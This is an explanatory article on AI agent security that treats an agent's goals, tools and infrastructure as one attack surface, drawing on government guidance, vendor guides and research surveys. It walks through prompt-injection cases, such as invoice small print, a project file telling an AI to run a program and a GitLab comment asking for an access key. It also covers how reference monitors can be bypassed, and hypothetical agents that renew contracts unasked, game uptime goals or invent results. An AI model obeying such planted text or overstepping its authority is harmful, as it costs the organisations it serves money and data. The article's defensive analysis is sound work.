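# AI Agents' Goals, Tools and Infrastructure as One Attack Surface

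## How goals, tools and infrastructure form one attack surface

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls software to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and handle payments. An agent's objective is the goal it pursues. Its tool access consists of the functions it may call and the permissions attached to them. Its infrastructure consists of the machines, networks, credentials, storage and shared services it relies on.

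Security analysts have begun to examine agents' goals, tools and infrastructure together, because a path to harm can run through all three. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write that tools, data sources and memory can each add weaknesses "across an interconnected attack surface". An attack surface is the set of points where someone can influence a system or make it act against its owner's interest. The term comes from the study of software break-ins and does not fit agents perfectly, because an agent can cost its owner money even when nobody has broken into anything.

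### The agent loop, with an invoice in it

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes a hypothetical company whose agent processes approved invoices. The agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is under the limit, a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one. An employee in the same position would recognise a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional payment software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules, but the agent may infer that paying serves the task.

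Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, reduces the loop to four moves: plan, select a tool, execute, update state. It ends when the agent has met the goal, has used up its budget or refuses to go on. With the invoice in it, one round looks like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, places the company's standing instructions and the user's request in the model's context, the text that the model reads before each choice. The objective enters here.
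2. The model plans: read the invoice, compare it with the purchase order, submit the payment.
3. The model selects a tool and writes a request for it, for example a call to the payment function with a vendor and an amount. This is where tool access matters, since the model can only use functions that the harness offers.
4. The harness passes the request on. The payment service checks the credential, applies its limits and moves the money. All of that is infrastructure, and so is any approval system between the request and the payment.
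5. The result goes back into the context, and the model chooses its next step.

Suppose that at step 5 the signing service returns a notice that the subscription ends tonight. The notice is now in the same context as the objective, and a model that reads it alongside an instruction to keep invoices moving may plan a step that nobody asked for. The influence is circular because the objective leads to a tool call, the call acts on infrastructure, and the infrastructure returns text that can change how the agent pursues its objective.

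### Three meanings of "objective"

"The agent's goal" can mean at least three things. It can mean the operator's instructions, which the company writes once for all tasks, such as "pay approved invoices from listed vendors and escalate anything unusual." It can mean the user's task, such as processing a single invoice. It can also mean the score that the developer used to train the model or that someone uses to test it, such as the share of invoices it completes without human help.

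The user's task doesn't mention the renewal. The operator's instructions may forbid it, if someone thought to include that rule. A score that counts completed invoices rewards it, because the work stops if the subscription isn't paid.

ASD's ACSC and its partners list goals and metrics as separate parts of an agent. The agent takes its goals from user directions (their example is "minimise downtime for this server"), and the designer uses metrics to judge how well the agent works. They also describe how a goal can go wrong without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because updates force reboots. They call this specification gaming. It is usually called reward hacking when the loophole earns a good score in training or testing.

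Which meaning of "goal" an analyst has in mind matters because different people can change each kind. A user can reword a task and an operator can rewrite the instructions, but only the developer can change what the model trained on, and that training has already shaped the model when a company deploys it.

### Where "attack surface" comes from

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the term "attack surface" informally for the Windows operating system. He listed 17 features that attackers were likely to use, among them open sockets (network connection points at which a program listens), guest accounts and files that anyone could change. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more and built a general model around the list. They proposed counting opportunities for attack because a count of known bugs leaves out the bugs nobody has found, and a count of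 security bulletins ignores how the owner has set up a particular machine.

Their attack surface has three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights. Targets are the programs or data the attacker wants to control, and enablers are the other programs and data he uses to get there. Channels are the means of communication he uses to reach them, and protocols are the rules of exchange. Access rights determine who may do what to which resource. If a thief tried to steal from the invoice company, its funds would be the target, the agent an enabler, email a channel, and the agent's payment credential an access right.

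In the formal version, system and attacker are both state machines, and the model combines them with a goal:

System-Under-Attack = (System ∥ Threat) × Goal

The attacker's goal is a condition on the state of the combined machine, such as "the attacker has administrator access to this host". The system has no goal of its own, which was a reasonable assumption for Windows.

Howard measured the attack surface by adding up weights. An open socket counted 1.0. A background service counted 0.4, with 0.8 more if it ran by default and 0.9 more if it ran as administrator. Howard and colleagues concede that, because this method measures each category separately, it does not distinguish a socket opened by an administrator-level service from one that belongs to an ordinary user. Both add the same amount to the total, although the second is less dangerous.

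In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) replaced the expert's list with a definition that non-experts could apply. They defined the attack surface as three sets taken together: entry and exit points, channels, and untrusted data items. An entry point is a function that receives data from outside, directly or through another function, such as a web server's login routine. An exit point is a function that sends data out, such as one that writes to a log file. Channels are the connections, such as sockets. Untrusted data items are stored data that both the system and an outsider can reach, such as files, cookies and database records. An attacker can write to a file that the system reads later.

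From this they prove that if one version of a system has everything another has plus at least one more such resource, all else being equal, then more attacks on it are possible. A larger surface measurement means that an attacker can probably exploit the existing flaws with less effort and do more damage, but they do not claim that the larger version has more flaws.

An invoice agent fits these definitions. The incoming invoice is an untrusted data item, the routine that reads it is an entry point, and the payment call is an exit point. In ordinary software the programmer has fixed which inputs can lead to which outputs, but in an agent, text from every entry point can end up in one context, and the model may respond by calling any tool it has. These interactions, which Howard's sum left out, are therefore a large part of the problem, so newer threat models trace whole paths.

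### Operational risk, and losses that nobody intended

Banks usually define operational risk as the risk of losing money because of inadequate or failed internal processes, people or systems, or because of external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. It comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, a standard banks use to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets).

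The standard's classification of losses covers hacking damage and theft of information, as well as data-entry errors, missed deadlines, misoperation of a model or system, and power cuts. A loss counts whether or not anybody meant harm, though intent affects its category. The unwanted renewal would probably go under failed process management, alongside system misoperation. It would fit poorly under internal fraud, which requires someone inside the firm to act with intent to defraud or to get round a rule.

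Attack-surface analysis starts with an adversary. Howard and colleagues define a threat as an adversary with the motive and ability to exploit a vulnerability. Manadhata and Wing treat the user in their model as the adversary. Their estimate of damage covers technical effects, such as gaining higher privileges, and leaves monetary loss as a possible extension. On a strict reading, the renewal is not an attack, because there is no adversary, no one has stolen a credential, and the harm is a business commitment.

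The older model does bend a little. Howard and colleagues note that in fault-tolerant computing the "threat" is simply the environment, and they let that part of the model stand for environmental failures with benign causes too. A lapsing subscription would qualify. The push to pay for it would not, since it arises within the system. Their definition of a vulnerability is more useful here. They take all the sequences of behaviour the actual system can produce and subtract those the intended system would produce:

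Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

An agent that renews the contract falls within that difference, and the formula does not include an attacker. Applying the formula requires knowing what "Intend" contains. This is easy for the paper's example, a program that should reject inputs longer than 512 bytes. For an agent with an open-ended task, it may be the hardest part of the analysis, and the invoice company presumably never wrote a rule about signing-service subscriptions.

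It is reasonable to place losses from attacks and losses from an agent's unprompted failures on one surface, because the same permission allows both. Their likelihoods still need to be estimated separately, because an attacker searches for the weakest path and tries it repeatedly, whereas an unprompted failure occurs as often as ordinary work produces the situation that triggers it. If attackers succeed half the time in a test, that rate is weak evidence of how often an agent will overstep by itself.

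### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In the invoice case, an attacker could send an invoice with small print saying that the payment will fail unless the recipient first renews the subscription at a given address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has succeeded at prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The Record, a security news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

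Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they work. Developers have tried to detect injected text, mark which part of the input is data, and train models to rank genuine instructions above text that only looks like instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data separate. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the post's author thinks it "very possible" that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

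The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a deputy that anyone can confuse. The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the file, and the billing records were lost.

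The compiler held authority from both the user and the system, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy insists that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone added the licence. He does not say that the user meant any harm, and the loss would have been the same either way. The loss required a request that named the wrong file, an overly broad permission, and a directory that held both the billing records and the statistics.

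ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a modern version, also hypothetical. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges through it, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

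Both cases depend on a trust boundary, where data or requests pass from something the owner does not control to something the owner relies on. Dehghantanha identifies two in an agent, one where outside content enters the context and one where the model's output reaches a tool. In the survey's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a popular project whose description file contains an instruction for any AI to download and run a program. The harm occurs only if both boundaries fail, with the agent first trusting the file and then running the command unchecked.

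### Least privilege and blast radius

The classic answer to the confused deputy is to give it less authority. Least privilege, one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. Howard and colleagues treat tightening access rights, one way to shrink an attack surface, as a special case of least privilege. The breaches of the principle that ASD's ACSC and its partners list include a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

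Agents make the principle harder to apply. The agent needs the payment function to pay the invoice, but it can use the same function to pay for the renewal. OpenAI therefore distinguishes access from authorisation. A valid credential may give the agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent could do there. The company using the agent would have to tie the permission to the task, for instance by allowing payment only against an existing purchase order.

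Blast radius is the harm still possible once an agent has gone wrong and the remaining controls have acted. OpenAI distinguishes it from the reachable surface, which is all the data, actions and destinations within the agent's reach, and from the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone else has to decide. For example, an agent might summarise customer cases and draft replies that a person must approve. The agent cannot send a damaging reply alone, but it has still read the sensitive records, and the approval step does not stop it from disclosing them by another permitted route.

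### Changing one part at a time

In the invoice case, suppose the agent has a standing instruction to keep invoices moving and may pay any listed vendor up to a limit, and the approval system passes every payment under that limit. The agent then renews the subscription, which commits the company to a contract it never chose.

If the goal is changed so that the instruction reads "pay this invoice, and report anything that prevents payment", the agent will probably report the lapsing subscription and stop. The permission and the lenient approval system are still there, but the agent no longer has a reason to use them. This is the least dependable of the three changes, since the model may misread the instruction and an attacker's small print can give the agent a reason again. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

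Suppose the agent has its old goal back, but the payment permission is changed so that the service accepts only payments that match a purchase order. The agent still concludes that it should renew and tries to, but the call fails. This protection works only if no other tool can achieve the same result. An agent that also has a browser and a stored company card may be able to pay that way instead, so OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as individually.

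If the goal and permission stay the same but the approval system now holds any new commitment for a person to review, the payment waits even though the agent's credential is valid and the amount is within the limit. How well this works depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer may quickly approve a request described as "payment to known vendor", so OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination.

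Any one of the changes can prevent the contract, so in this arrangement the harm needs all three parts. An invented example can show that such paths exist, and that an inspector who looked at the instruction, the permission or the approval rule separately could pass each as sensible, but it cannot show how common such paths are. A better goal makes the attempt less likely, while the other two changes limit what an attempt can achieve, whether the agent was mistaken or an attacker misled it.

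A tool update can also open an attack path, even if no one has changed the agent or its instructions. OpenAI points out that a connector that can only read today may gain a write function in its next update. Hardy's compiler went wrong in the same way.

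## Threat models of the whole agent system

A threat model describes what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, and by what routes. For an agent, the routes matter most because a weakness in one component may be harmless until an attacker combines it with a weakness in another. Analysts have mapped these routes in several ways since late 2025. Their maps overlap heavily on tools and infrastructure but place the agent's objective quite differently.

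### Entry points, attackers' goals and paths

Dehghantanha and his co-author Sajad Homayoun screened about 100 works on agent security and read about 40 in full. They sorted the attacks by where they enter, what the attacker wants and how the attack proceeds. Their diagram of an agent numbers ten attack surfaces, and their summary table groups the attacks under eight headings. Two of these concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the model's context. In simpler wording, the table runs as follows:

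| Where the attack enters | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can gain | Where the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content | A way to write to the agent, or content it will read | Data theft, rule-breaking, extra privileges | The session |
| RAG: indexing documents | The ability to change the collection | Data theft, rule-breaking, a lasting foothold, supply-chain compromise | The index |
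| RAG: retrieving documents | Unvetted sources or weak access rules | Data theft, rule-breaking | Does not apply |
| Tools | A tool with loose checks on its inputs | Rule-breaking, extra privileges, wasted resources | The workspace |
| Connected services | Credentials broader than the task needs | Data theft, extra privileges, wasted resources, fraud | The credential |
| Memory | Memory that the agent can write to | Data theft, rule-breaking, a lasting foothold | The memory |
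| Other agents | An open message channel or weak identity checks | Rule-breaking, a lasting foothold | The network of agents |
| Supply chain | The owner's trust in a plugin or software package | A lasting foothold, supply-chain compromise | The update channel |

The third column lists seven attacker goals, which are separate from the agent's own objective. "Rule-breaking" covers wrong outputs as well as forbidden actions, and "wasted resources" includes running up the victim's bills, which the paper calls "Denial of Cash". The paper classes data theft, wasted resources and fraud as outcomes. It classes extra privileges, a lasting foothold and supply-chain compromise as enablers, which help the attacker carry out a later step. Rule-breaking can be either. A planted entry in an agent's memory is an enabler, so a defender who finds one may still have time to prevent the loss.

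Fraud appears in only one row, the one for connected services. A fraudulent payment by the invoice agent would go through the payment service, but the attack would probably begin with the content of an invoice, which is in another row. To connect the rows, Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five paths:

- **Direct prompt to tool.** A user types a request that leads the model to issue a harmful command.
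- **Outside content to tool.** The instruction sits in a web page, file or email, sometimes for days, until the agent reads it and acts on it.
- **Cross-tool pivot.** The attacker misuses one tool to prepare the ground for another, for instance by having a code tool write a file that later misleads a file reader. Each step can look harmless.
- **Poisoned index.** The attacker plants a document in the collection, and a later question brings it into the context.
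- **Multi-agent hop.** A compromised agent sends malicious prompts or forged messages to other agents.

The paper says these paths cover most observed exploits, but it gives no tally by path. The evidence is also uneven. Evidence of attacks through tools and retrieval comes mainly from peer-reviewed work. For example, Tong Liu and colleagues found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks that let an attacker run code remotely. Evidence on defences against threats between agents comes largely from preprints.

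### Attackers, and an agent that is not one

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five classes of adversary: an outsider with no special access, someone who controls content the agent may read, someone who compromises a component the agent depends on, an insider or developer, and a compromised outside service. These classes do not include the agent itself pursuing its own task.

The unwanted subscription renewal therefore doesn't fit naturally among them. The signing service sent a true notice, the user asked for something reasonable, and nobody tampered with the agent. The nearest fit is the developer, since the paper accepts that an insider's error can also get past outside defences, and a vague standing instruction might count as an error. The paper does list the integrity of the agent's behaviour as an asset to protect, meaning that the agent follows the intended policies and goals. But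 the danger it names for that asset is that the agent will follow an attacker's instructions instead.

Their account of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the security policy to hold, has a similar gap. They count the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the operator's standing instructions as part of this base, but they also advise treating the model as an untrusted source of code whose output needs checking. These positions are compatible because tampering with the weights would undermine everything built on them, but leaving them intact guarantees very little. A company can keep every attacker away from a model and still deploy one that learned in training to finish tasks by any means.

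### The causal threat graph and its measures

Dehghantanha and Homayoun combine the pieces in a causal threat graph. Each node is a stage of the agent's work or a state of the system, and each arrow shows how trouble at one node leads to trouble at the next. The analyst labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and the condition it needs, and marks where a defence could break the link.

For a malicious invoice, the graph might be a single chain from invoice to context to payment request to payment. Text extraction must preserve the small print, the model must obey it, and the payment service must accept the request. Blocking any one of these steps stops the payment.

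The graph is acyclic, meaning no arrow leads back to an earlier node. An agent works in a loop, so the analyst has to draw a new copy of the stages for each round. This is manageable for three rounds, but awkward for an agent that runs for days or acts on a memory someone planted a month earlier.

The authors also propose measures that a company could compute from an agent's logs. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that violates the policy:

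Unsafe Action Rate = scenarios with a violation ÷ all scenarios

The Unsafe Action Rate depends on the mix of scenarios, which include ordinary tasks as well as attacks. For example, a hypothetical agent that violates the policy in 40% of attack scenarios and 2% of ordinary ones would have a rate of 21% if half the scenarios were attacks and 5.8% if a tenth were. Reporting each type of scenario separately avoids this problem, and the paper suggests a fixed number of trials for each kind of attack.

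They also advise running each case several times and counting an attack as successful if any run succeeds, since an attacker can try again. If the runs are independent, an attack that works in 5% of runs has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20.

Privilege-Escalation Distance is the length of the shortest route through the graph from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

Privilege-Escalation Distance = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

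Each arrow counts as one step unless the analyst decides otherwise, so the malicious invoice is three steps from the payment. The paper treats a longer distance as more barriers for the attacker, but this is true only if the added steps can stop an attack. If the company adds a second model that rewrites each invoice before the agent reads it, the distance rises to four, but the attacker is no worse off if the rewriting preserves the small print. The measure also ignores every route except the shortest, so a company could add ten more routes of the same length without changing it.

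The measure closest to the renewal problem is the Out-of-Role Action Rate, the share of an agent's actions that its written role does not allow. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a high rate as a sign of drift, a poor specification or a compromise, and only a compromise needs an attacker. The Unsafe Action Rate would also register an unprompted overstep. Both measures depend on a written rule, so a renewal that no policy forbids would not count towards either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun outline a test harness but report no scores for a working agent, so these measures remain proposals.

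### Where other analysts put the goal

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, put Agent Goal Hijack first in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or its path to a decision, which assumes an attacker. The next entry, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, is broader. Its causes include poisoned inputs, but also ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges, which can do damage without an attacker. The renewal would therefore count as a tool problem on OWASP's list, even though a badly expressed goal helped to cause it.

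The third entry is Identity and Privilege Abuse. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the remaining seven: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory & Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation and Rogue Agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun had compared their own categories with an older OWASP list for language-model applications in general, and found no dedicated category for agent memory or for messages between agents. The agentic list has an entry for each. Such a list works well as a checklist, but it doesn't show how one entry leads to another.

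ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They put goals under behaviour, alongside deception and unexpected capabilities. One of their hypothetical cases shows how hard the groups are to separate. A company gives a software-update agent broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies file this case under behaviour, but it is equally a case of excessive privilege and of infrastructure that didn't check whether the insider had the authority to make the request.

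Another of their cases begins without an attacker. A small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them repeatedly replan and hand tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, and others accept them as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system.

The agencies call component-level analysis insufficient because failures like this arise between components. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Its users list the losses they want to avoid, diagram who or what controls each process, and ask under what conditions each control action would be unsafe. At the invoice company, "pay" would be unsafe whenever the payment creates a commitment that nobody approved. This holds whether an attacker, a vague instruction or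 a training score led to the payment, so analysts can apply the method to an agent's goals without first deciding who or what caused them.

OpenAI's guide recommends starting with separate components instead, because they are easier to threat-model than a broad system. It suggests beginning with credentials, the environment the agent runs in, the points that check its requests, and its tools. Analysts then combine the results, trace each path from low-trust content to a serious effect, and identify an independent boundary that limits the effect. The two approaches can lead to the same analysis, but a team that starts with components might run out of time before it traces any path, and would then miss the coordination failure.

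The agencies also suggest that operators compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, and use cryptographic checks to detect changes to task definitions. These controls would catch an attacker who rewrote the invoice agent's instructions. They would probably do little about the renewal, because the agent had the instruction the company approved but read it too broadly.

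### A goal as a place and as a property

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, give each threat several labels instead of one. Drawing on 66 studies, they describe 32 families of threats in the form

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the surface the threat affects, such as memory or tools. B is the boundary through which the threat enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and a tool. P is the security property it violates, and A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. Each label can take several values.

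This scheme treats the goal as both a surface and a property. The surface, "Goal and State", consists of the agent's objective, its constraints and its record of progress. The property, "Goal Integrity", holds when the agent pursues its authorised objective without adversarial redirection. An analyst can therefore record that an attack changed what the agent was doing without changing the stored goal. For example, in AgentDojo, a set of tests for tool-using agents, researchers hide instructions in the data that a tool returns. The user's task stays in the context, but the agent stops pursuing it. Baek and colleagues label the affected surfaces as reasoning and tools, the boundary as agent–tool, and the violated properties as goal integrity and authorisation.

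Their scheme also includes specification gaming and reward hacking, which they count as security threats when something or someone can manipulate or exploit the reward, the feedback or the test for completion. The renewal half fits, because an agent scored on completed invoices would gain by renewing. But no adversary redirected the agent, so by their definition its goal integrity may still be intact. This taxonomy gives the objective more attention than the others here, but it still treats an adversary as the normal case.

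The labels help an analyst compare many threats, but they do not record which step came first. A causal graph records that order, so it shows how a single threat unfolds.

Baek and colleagues then examined how much researchers have tested these threats. They map 22 studies that attacked agents and released code, prompts or other materials, along with 11 benchmarks, but do not grade each threat or calculate an overall score. Most of this work concerns prompts, memory and tools, with less on human oversight and attacks that persist from one session to the next. Sixteen of the 22 studies and ten of the 11 benchmarks used a single agent, and seven of the studies tested a defence. They caution that these figures describe their selection and not the whole field.

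The selection matters especially for goals because a study qualified only if it carried out at least one attack. This excluded research on agents that overstep without an attacker, so the map is no evidence of how much of that research exists.

Benchmarks also use the phrase "attack success" for different events. Baek and colleagues distinguish three stages, which are a change in the model's response, a change in the agent's goal or chosen action, and an unauthorised change in the outside world. An invoice agent that writes "I will renew the subscription" has reached the first stage or perhaps the second. A company that computes an Unsafe Action Rate has to decide which stage counts as a violation before it can compare its figure with anyone else's.

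### Attacks on intent

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes an "epistemic" attack surface, made up of the places where defenders do not fully understand what their systems are doing. Attackers can exploit it through evidence, delegated authority, what human supervisors are able to take in, or the interpretation of intent, where the target is the gap between what someone wants and what the agent takes the goal to be.

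An attack on intent works because a goal never fully specifies what the person setting it wants. A company might tell a cyber-defence agent to "reduce alert volume", hoping for fewer false alarms. If the agent does this by silencing noisy signals, an intruder can hide among them. Or the company might tell the agent to contain suspicious machines. If the agent judges suspicion by a short list of signs, an intruder can escape containment by avoiding those signs.

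In both examples the agent keeps the goal it received, and the attacker gains from the way it carries that goal out. This differs from OWASP's goal hijack, in which malicious content changes the objective or the path to a decision. Dykstra's category includes injected instructions, but it also covers attacks without them, which a filter that looks for commands would miss. For example, an attacker could send the invoice agent a false notice that a subscription is about to lapse, and the agent would act on it because its goal is to keep invoices moving.

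Dykstra also explains how the categories reinforce one another. A vague goal makes excessive authority easier to justify, and excessive authority allows misleading evidence to have real consequences. The account is conceptual, and its three running examples illustrate the argument but don't measure how often such attacks occur. It also connects attacks with unprompted failures. Both depend on the same gap between purpose and interpretation, so an attacker only has to find a situation in which the agent would go wrong anyway and then create it.

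### Two rules that limit combinations

A full map takes time, so a company may need a quick test before it connects an agent to anything. It can check for what the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, which is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. If any one of the three is missing, that theft fails.

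Meta published a broader version in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a fresh session, Meta's rule calls for supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

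The main difference is that Meta's rule also covers actions that change state. Suppose the invoice agent has no email or web access and can only pay listed vendors. It might pass Willison's test, which concerns data theft, although it could leak a few words through a payment reference. Under Meta's rule, it has all three properties because it reads outside invoices, uses the company's financial system and moves money.

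An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads messages from strangers and edits a public website can deface the site without any private data. Limiting the assessment to one session can also miss attacks that span sessions. An agent may read a malicious document on Monday, save a note about it, and use the note on Tuesday in a session that appears to have no untrusted input. Baek and colleagues describe tests that plant the memory in one phase and exploit it in a later one. Agents that share a memory could likewise have all three properties between them, even if each has only two.

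Both rules are defences against prompt injection that work whatever the agent's objective is. That makes them easy to apply, but they offer less protection against unprompted failures. If the invoice company let its agent read only internal records, the agent would satisfy Meta's rule, but it could still learn from the company's calendar that the subscription was about to lapse, and renew it.

### Counting the paths

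Both rules treat harm as a combination, which suggests that the combined surface grows as a product and not as a sum. A small example tests the idea, with invented numbers throughout. An agent reads three untrusted inputs: supplier emails, invoices and web pages. It can reach four protected resources: the customer list, contracts, bank details and payroll. It has two outbound channels, email and web requests. A leak needs one of each, so the number of possible leak paths is

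3 × 4 × 2 = 24

If the company adds one more input, one more resource and one more channel, the product rises from 24 to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60, while the sum rises only from 9 to 12. If the company instead removes every outbound channel, the product falls to 3 × 4 × 0 = 0, but the sum is still 7. Howard's weighted total for Windows was also a sum, so it could not show that closing off one category had made the others harmless.

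The product is correct only if every input can influence the use of every resource and every channel. This is roughly true of an agent that puts everything in one context, but not if the company divides the work between agents. Suppose one agent has two inputs, two resources and one channel, and another has the remaining input, two resources and one channel. There are now 4 + 2 = 6 paths, although the company as a whole has the same inputs, resources and channels. The reduction disappears if the two agents share a memory or can instruct each other.

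The number of attack paths alone does not show how likely an attack is to succeed, because some paths are far easier to exploit than others, and paths that share components tend to be vulnerable or secure together. Suppose each path has a 1% chance of working in a given year. If the paths were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 21% with 24 paths and 45% with 60. If they all depended on the same flaw in the email filter, the chance would be 1% in both cases. The true figure could lie anywhere between 1% and the figure for independent paths.

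The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the system. Treating payroll as 12 monthly files instead of one resource would raise the original 24 paths to 90, without giving an attacker anything new. A count is therefore useful for comparing two designs that the same analyst has described in the same way, but not much use for comparing two companies.

Even a count of zero covers only leaks. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete the contracts. The count also depends on a complete list of channels, because an analyst who forgets one will multiply by the wrong number.

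The product also omits the agent's objective. If the company removed all three untrusted inputs instead of the channels, the count of leak paths would again be zero. But the agent would still have four protected resources and two ways to send them out, which gives it eight routes for disclosing something on its own initiative if it came to treat disclosure as part of the job.

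## Arguments about where security should be enforced

Threat models describe how an agent can cause harm, but not which component should prevent it. Some security researchers would have a component outside the model check every action. AI laboratories emphasise training more, because only the model can interpret what a request means. A third view, common among government agencies and security companies, is that the problems with agents are mostly old mistakes in managing identities and permissions, which organisations already know how to avoid.

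### The model as an untrusted program

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper published in May 2026 and later revised, gives the fullest statement of the first view. The paper, written at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, compares the model to a program on an ordinary computer. An operating system limits the requests a program can make and checks them, because it does not assume the program is trustworthy. The paper proposes enforcing rules on agents in the same way at the action boundary, meaning the interfaces through which an agent reads or changes protected resources such as files, commands and network connections.

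Their trusted computing base includes the operating system, the policy, the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) and the reference monitor, which allows or refuses each requested action according to the policy. It excludes the model, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun counted the model's weights as part of the base.

When security is enforced outside the model, the owner doesn't need to know why the model made a forbidden request. An attacker may have misled it, it may have made a mistake, or it may have learned in training to finish tasks by any means. The request fails in every case, so this approach also covers failures that no attacker caused, which most threat models leave out. The paper doesn't count a forbidden action as a security violation if the monitor blocks it in time. By that standard, an invoice agent that tries to pay a stranger ten times a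 day is secure as long as every attempt fails, even though few companies would keep using it.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, argues against relying on a model for security. Processors can mark a region of memory as data that must never run as code, and this protection works every time. A version that worked 99% of the time would be a poor foundation because attackers would look for the other 1%. No one can prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly, though engineers can sometimes prove this for a small conventional program.

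### One request through the controls

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where teams store code and discuss problems with it in threads called issues. Under least privilege, the agent could open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but could not use anything else in GitLab or the programmer's browser session.

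Suppose a stranger has added a comment on issue 745 telling any AI agent to copy the project's access key from the settings page into its reply. The agent requests the issue, the reference monitor allows the request under its policy, and the comment enters the model's context. The model follows the comment's instructions and requests the settings page. The monitor blocks this request because the policy covers only issue 745. It does not have to recognise the comment as an attack to do so.

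The model might then try another route, such as downloading the settings page with a command instead of the browser. Complete mediation means checking every request against the policy. The monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy for outgoing network traffic, as long as they together cover every relevant action. If the download command bypasses them all, the agent can get the key despite the policy.

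Access checks control whether the agent may use something, but not what it does with the information afterwards. If the agent fixed a login problem for the programmer that morning, a private key may still be in its context and could end up in a comment it writes on the issue. Information flow control labels data by origin or sensitivity and limits where labelled data may go. If the key is labelled "secret" and outsiders can read the issue, the monitor blocks the comment, even though the agent has permission to write one.

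*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which a proxy controls an agent's access to a company's data. The proxy learns the agent's identity from the platform, so an agent cannot pose as one with wider permissions. A rule for a particular agent can only narrow the access that the data's owner allows. The design still depends on the platform, the proxy, the connector, the backend and the owner of the data policy, and it does not secure messages between agents.

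### Open problems in the systems approach

The policy for issue 745 was easy to write because the task was one sentence about one page. But the programmer might next ask the agent to summarise the issue, and the agent's permissions would have to change. The system could clear the agent's context before writing a new policy, which is safe but makes the agent forget its earlier work. If the system keeps the context, the stranger's comment may influence the new permissions. Phone apps mostly avoid this problem because a developer builds each app for a fixed purpose and can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it.

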